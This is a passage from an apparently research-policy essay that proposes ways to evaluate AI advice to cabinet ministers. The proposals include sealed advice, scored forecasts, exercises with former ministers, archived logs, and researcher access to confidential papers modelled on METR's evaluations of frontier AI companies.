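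Hospitals already test AI models by hiding their output from clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital. For six months in 2024, it made predictions for 1,052 admissions and stored the results where clinicians could not see them. Hiding the output also makes approval easier. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that local governance teams could approve an AI as a service evaluation because its results did not influence care.

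Sealing the advice beforehand matters because a model questioned years later may have learned how events turned out. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared six language models' reasoning about Romanian bills with the bills' official justifications. Such comparisons are easy to run, but a published justification may omit a politician's real reasons.

Sealing the AI's advice until after ministers decide would let researchers measure how often the two disagree and whose forecasts were better. It would not show what would have happened under the options ministers rejected. For example, if the AI recommends a grant programme and the minister decides against it, researchers can't find out how many people would have applied.

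It also cannot show what ministers would do with the advice. *AI as an intervention* treats such "silent trials" as preparation for randomised trials, and an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, illustrates why. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care doctors chose treatments for difficult cases. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have given the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Doctors working alone chose it 47.1% of the time, so a silent trial would have given a hospital good reason to reject the AI. But doctors who saw the recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. Their improvement over doctors working alone could be due to chance, but they clearly did better than the AI's recommendations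 would have done alone.

Sealed advice could cause a political problem for governments that hospitals mostly avoid. If a policy fails and the stored advice turns out to have opposed it, the opposition will say that the government ignored its own AI, even though no minister saw the warning. The release date and rules would have to be public before the trial began. Governments would have little standard practice to copy, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that even hospital studies of this kind vary in their terms and reporting and lack formal guidance.

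### Forecasts that can be scored

Each submission could include a few forecasting questions with a set date, such as whether a grant programme will receive more than 450 applications by the end of March. The official would write down a probability for each, then the minister would, and both could revise theirs after seeing the AI's.

A common way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, the average of:

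(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the official gives 60%, the AI gives 80% and applications exceed 450, the official scores 0.16 and the AI scores 0.04.

Because the minister now makes a first estimate, researchers could calculate a weight on advice. They could also reveal the scores to only some offices and test whether the feedback improves people's judgment of when to trust the AI.

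A study of forecasts needs far fewer cases than a study of policy decisions. Suppose the AI improves the average score from 0.20 to 0.15, and the difference in score between paired forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.2. Then about 125 independent forecasts would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The standard deviation is a guess that a small pilot could check.

Officials might choose easy questions to protect their record, so somebody else should write the questions. Ministers might also give too much attention to what can be counted. The number of applications to a programme is easy to score, but it is not enough to judge whether the programme was worth having.

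### Former ministers and old logs

Researchers could not ethically give a serving minister advice they knew to be wrong, but they could give it to former ministers in an exercise. Each group of participants would receive a realistic problem, officials to question and limited time. Some groups would also receive AI advice, and researchers would put errors in a randomly chosen share of it, making sure that participants had a fair chance of finding them.

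An exercise like this could show whether experienced politicians catch wrong advice and whether discussion helps. It could also attribute the same advice to the AI in one version and to an official in another. Because the sample would be small, each former minister should take part in several cases to make effects easier to detect. An audience of journalists or former colleagues would restore some of the political pressure that former ministers no longer face.

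Logs could show how leaders use AI when no researcher is present. A government would keep every question, answer and draft, along with the exact version of the model, and later open the records to researchers. The records could show how often a leader reworded a question before accepting the answer, but not what the leader would have decided without the AI.

People who know that the official system keeps a log may switch to their own phones. Researchers could estimate how common this is, without any individual admitting it, by using a list experiment, which Dietrich and colleagues recommend for topics that elites are reluctant to discuss. Half of the officials see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I used a private chatbot for official work this month". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of officials had used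 a private chatbot for official work that month.

### Judging decisions without a right answer

The simplest outcome to measure is whether the minister's choice moved towards the AI's recommendation, but such a move would show only that the advice had influence, not that it improved the decision.

Sivaraman and colleagues found a way to measure the quality of decisions when doctors disagree. Before recruiting participants, they had five sepsis experts rate every treatment option for every case. Doctors working alone chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, so the cases had no obvious answer. The researchers could still compare each choice with the experts' ratings.

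In a cabinet trial, a panel of former officials and politicians from several parties could rate the options before anyone saw the AI's advice or the minister's choice. This works best for the parts of a decision that depend on expertise, such as whether a programme can start on time. Panel members will disagree about whether a tax cut matters more than a hospital, and averaging their answers would produce a policy nobody voted for. The panel could also mark down an AI proposal for being unusual even though it was better.

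Researchers should also record more than whether people accept or reject the advice. When the sepsis recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a treatment next to it on a grid of possible doses, and those choices were far more likely to be the best one than choices further away. Similarly, if a draft budget is £20 million, the AI recommends £50 million and the minister settles on £40 million, the minister has used the advice despite rejecting the AI's figure.

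Researchers could also measure how many options the minister considered and whether the government later reversed the decision. Reversals are rare and often follow political changes, so they would be hard to interpret in a trial of 600 submissions. The quality of the written submission is a poor substitute for any of these measures, judging by the clinical trials in which better notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients. Researchers should register their chosen measure before the trial starts, because a government with ten outcomes to pick from could probably find one that looks favourable.

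### Consent and democratic objections

Ministers can agree to take part, but the people affected by their decisions usually cannot. Withholding an annex at random is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the annex helps. That justification weakens as evidence accumulates, so the trial needs a rule for stopping early. The trial should also exclude decisions about named individuals, such as deportations.

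Some people will object to a lottery deciding what an elected minister reads. Private offices already make such choices every day without recording them, but a random draw is harder to defend in parliament than an official's judgement. Letting ministers ask for any withheld annex would answer much of this objection, though it would make the trial less precise.

The supplier is a more serious concern, because the Korean pension experiment suggests that the choice of model could shift policy before anyone votes on it. Parliament should know which model the government is testing, who pays for it and who wrote its instructions.

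A disadvantage of openness is that ministers who know about a trial may behave differently. Zelizer excluded party leaders and the caucus chair because they knew the purpose of the study, which suggests that most participants did not. A cabinet trial could hardly be kept secret in the same way, but researchers could tell ministers and parliament about it without revealing which outcome they considered most important.

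### Letting researchers see confidential papers

Researchers would need to read papers that the public cannot. AI companies have recently had to solve a similar problem, since outside evaluators cannot judge a company's safety without seeing commercial secrets. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

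In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR discloses that its evaluators had read five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report, and it tries to mark every conclusion that depends on private evidence. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the staff's reports.

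A government could give a few researchers with security clearance the same kind of access. The government could remove names and secret facts from their report, but not the overall results, and the researchers would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. Both sides would have to agree to publish before either saw the results, because governments would otherwise tend to release only the trials with flattering results.

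Cabinet results, unlike company results, would be hard to anonymise. With only 20 ministries, a table of results by ministry would identify each minister, and even comparing large and small departments might reveal who had disagreed with colleagues. The report would therefore have to combine ministries and omit some comparisons researchers would want. Readers could not check the underlying papers and would have to trust the researchers, though a second team with the same access could repeat the analysis.

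### Which studies to run first

The study designs that could settle the most questions are generally the hardest to arrange. In this table, 1 is best, and the rankings are judgements, not calculations.

| Design | What it could settle | Rank by what it could settle | Rank by feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI annex at random | Whether seeing AI advice changes ministers' decisions | 1 | 6 |
| Exercises with former ministers | Whether experienced politicians catch wrong advice | 2 | 3 |
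| Staggered access | Whether the effect grows or fades with use | 3 | 4 |
| Scored forecasts | Whether AI improves the forecasts behind decisions | 4 | 2 |
| Sealed advice | How often the AI and ministers disagree | 5 | 1 |
| Archived logs | How leaders word questions and choose among answers | 6 | 5 |

Giving ministries access to AI advice at different times ranks below the exercises because one government has too few ministries to produce a clear result. Logs are easy to keep, but researchers may have to wait decades to read them.

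A government could begin with a year of sealed advice and scored forecasts. This would cost little, and it would not influence policy if ministers saw the AI's forecasts only after deciding. If the AI's forecasts were worse than the officials', there would be little reason to show them to ministers. If they were better, the government could use the same system to release the AI's annexes on a random half of routine submissions, leaving out a few ministries for comparison. The United Arab Emirates would be an obvious site because an AI already assesses every item before its cabinet, and withholding some of those assessments at random would require only a small change.
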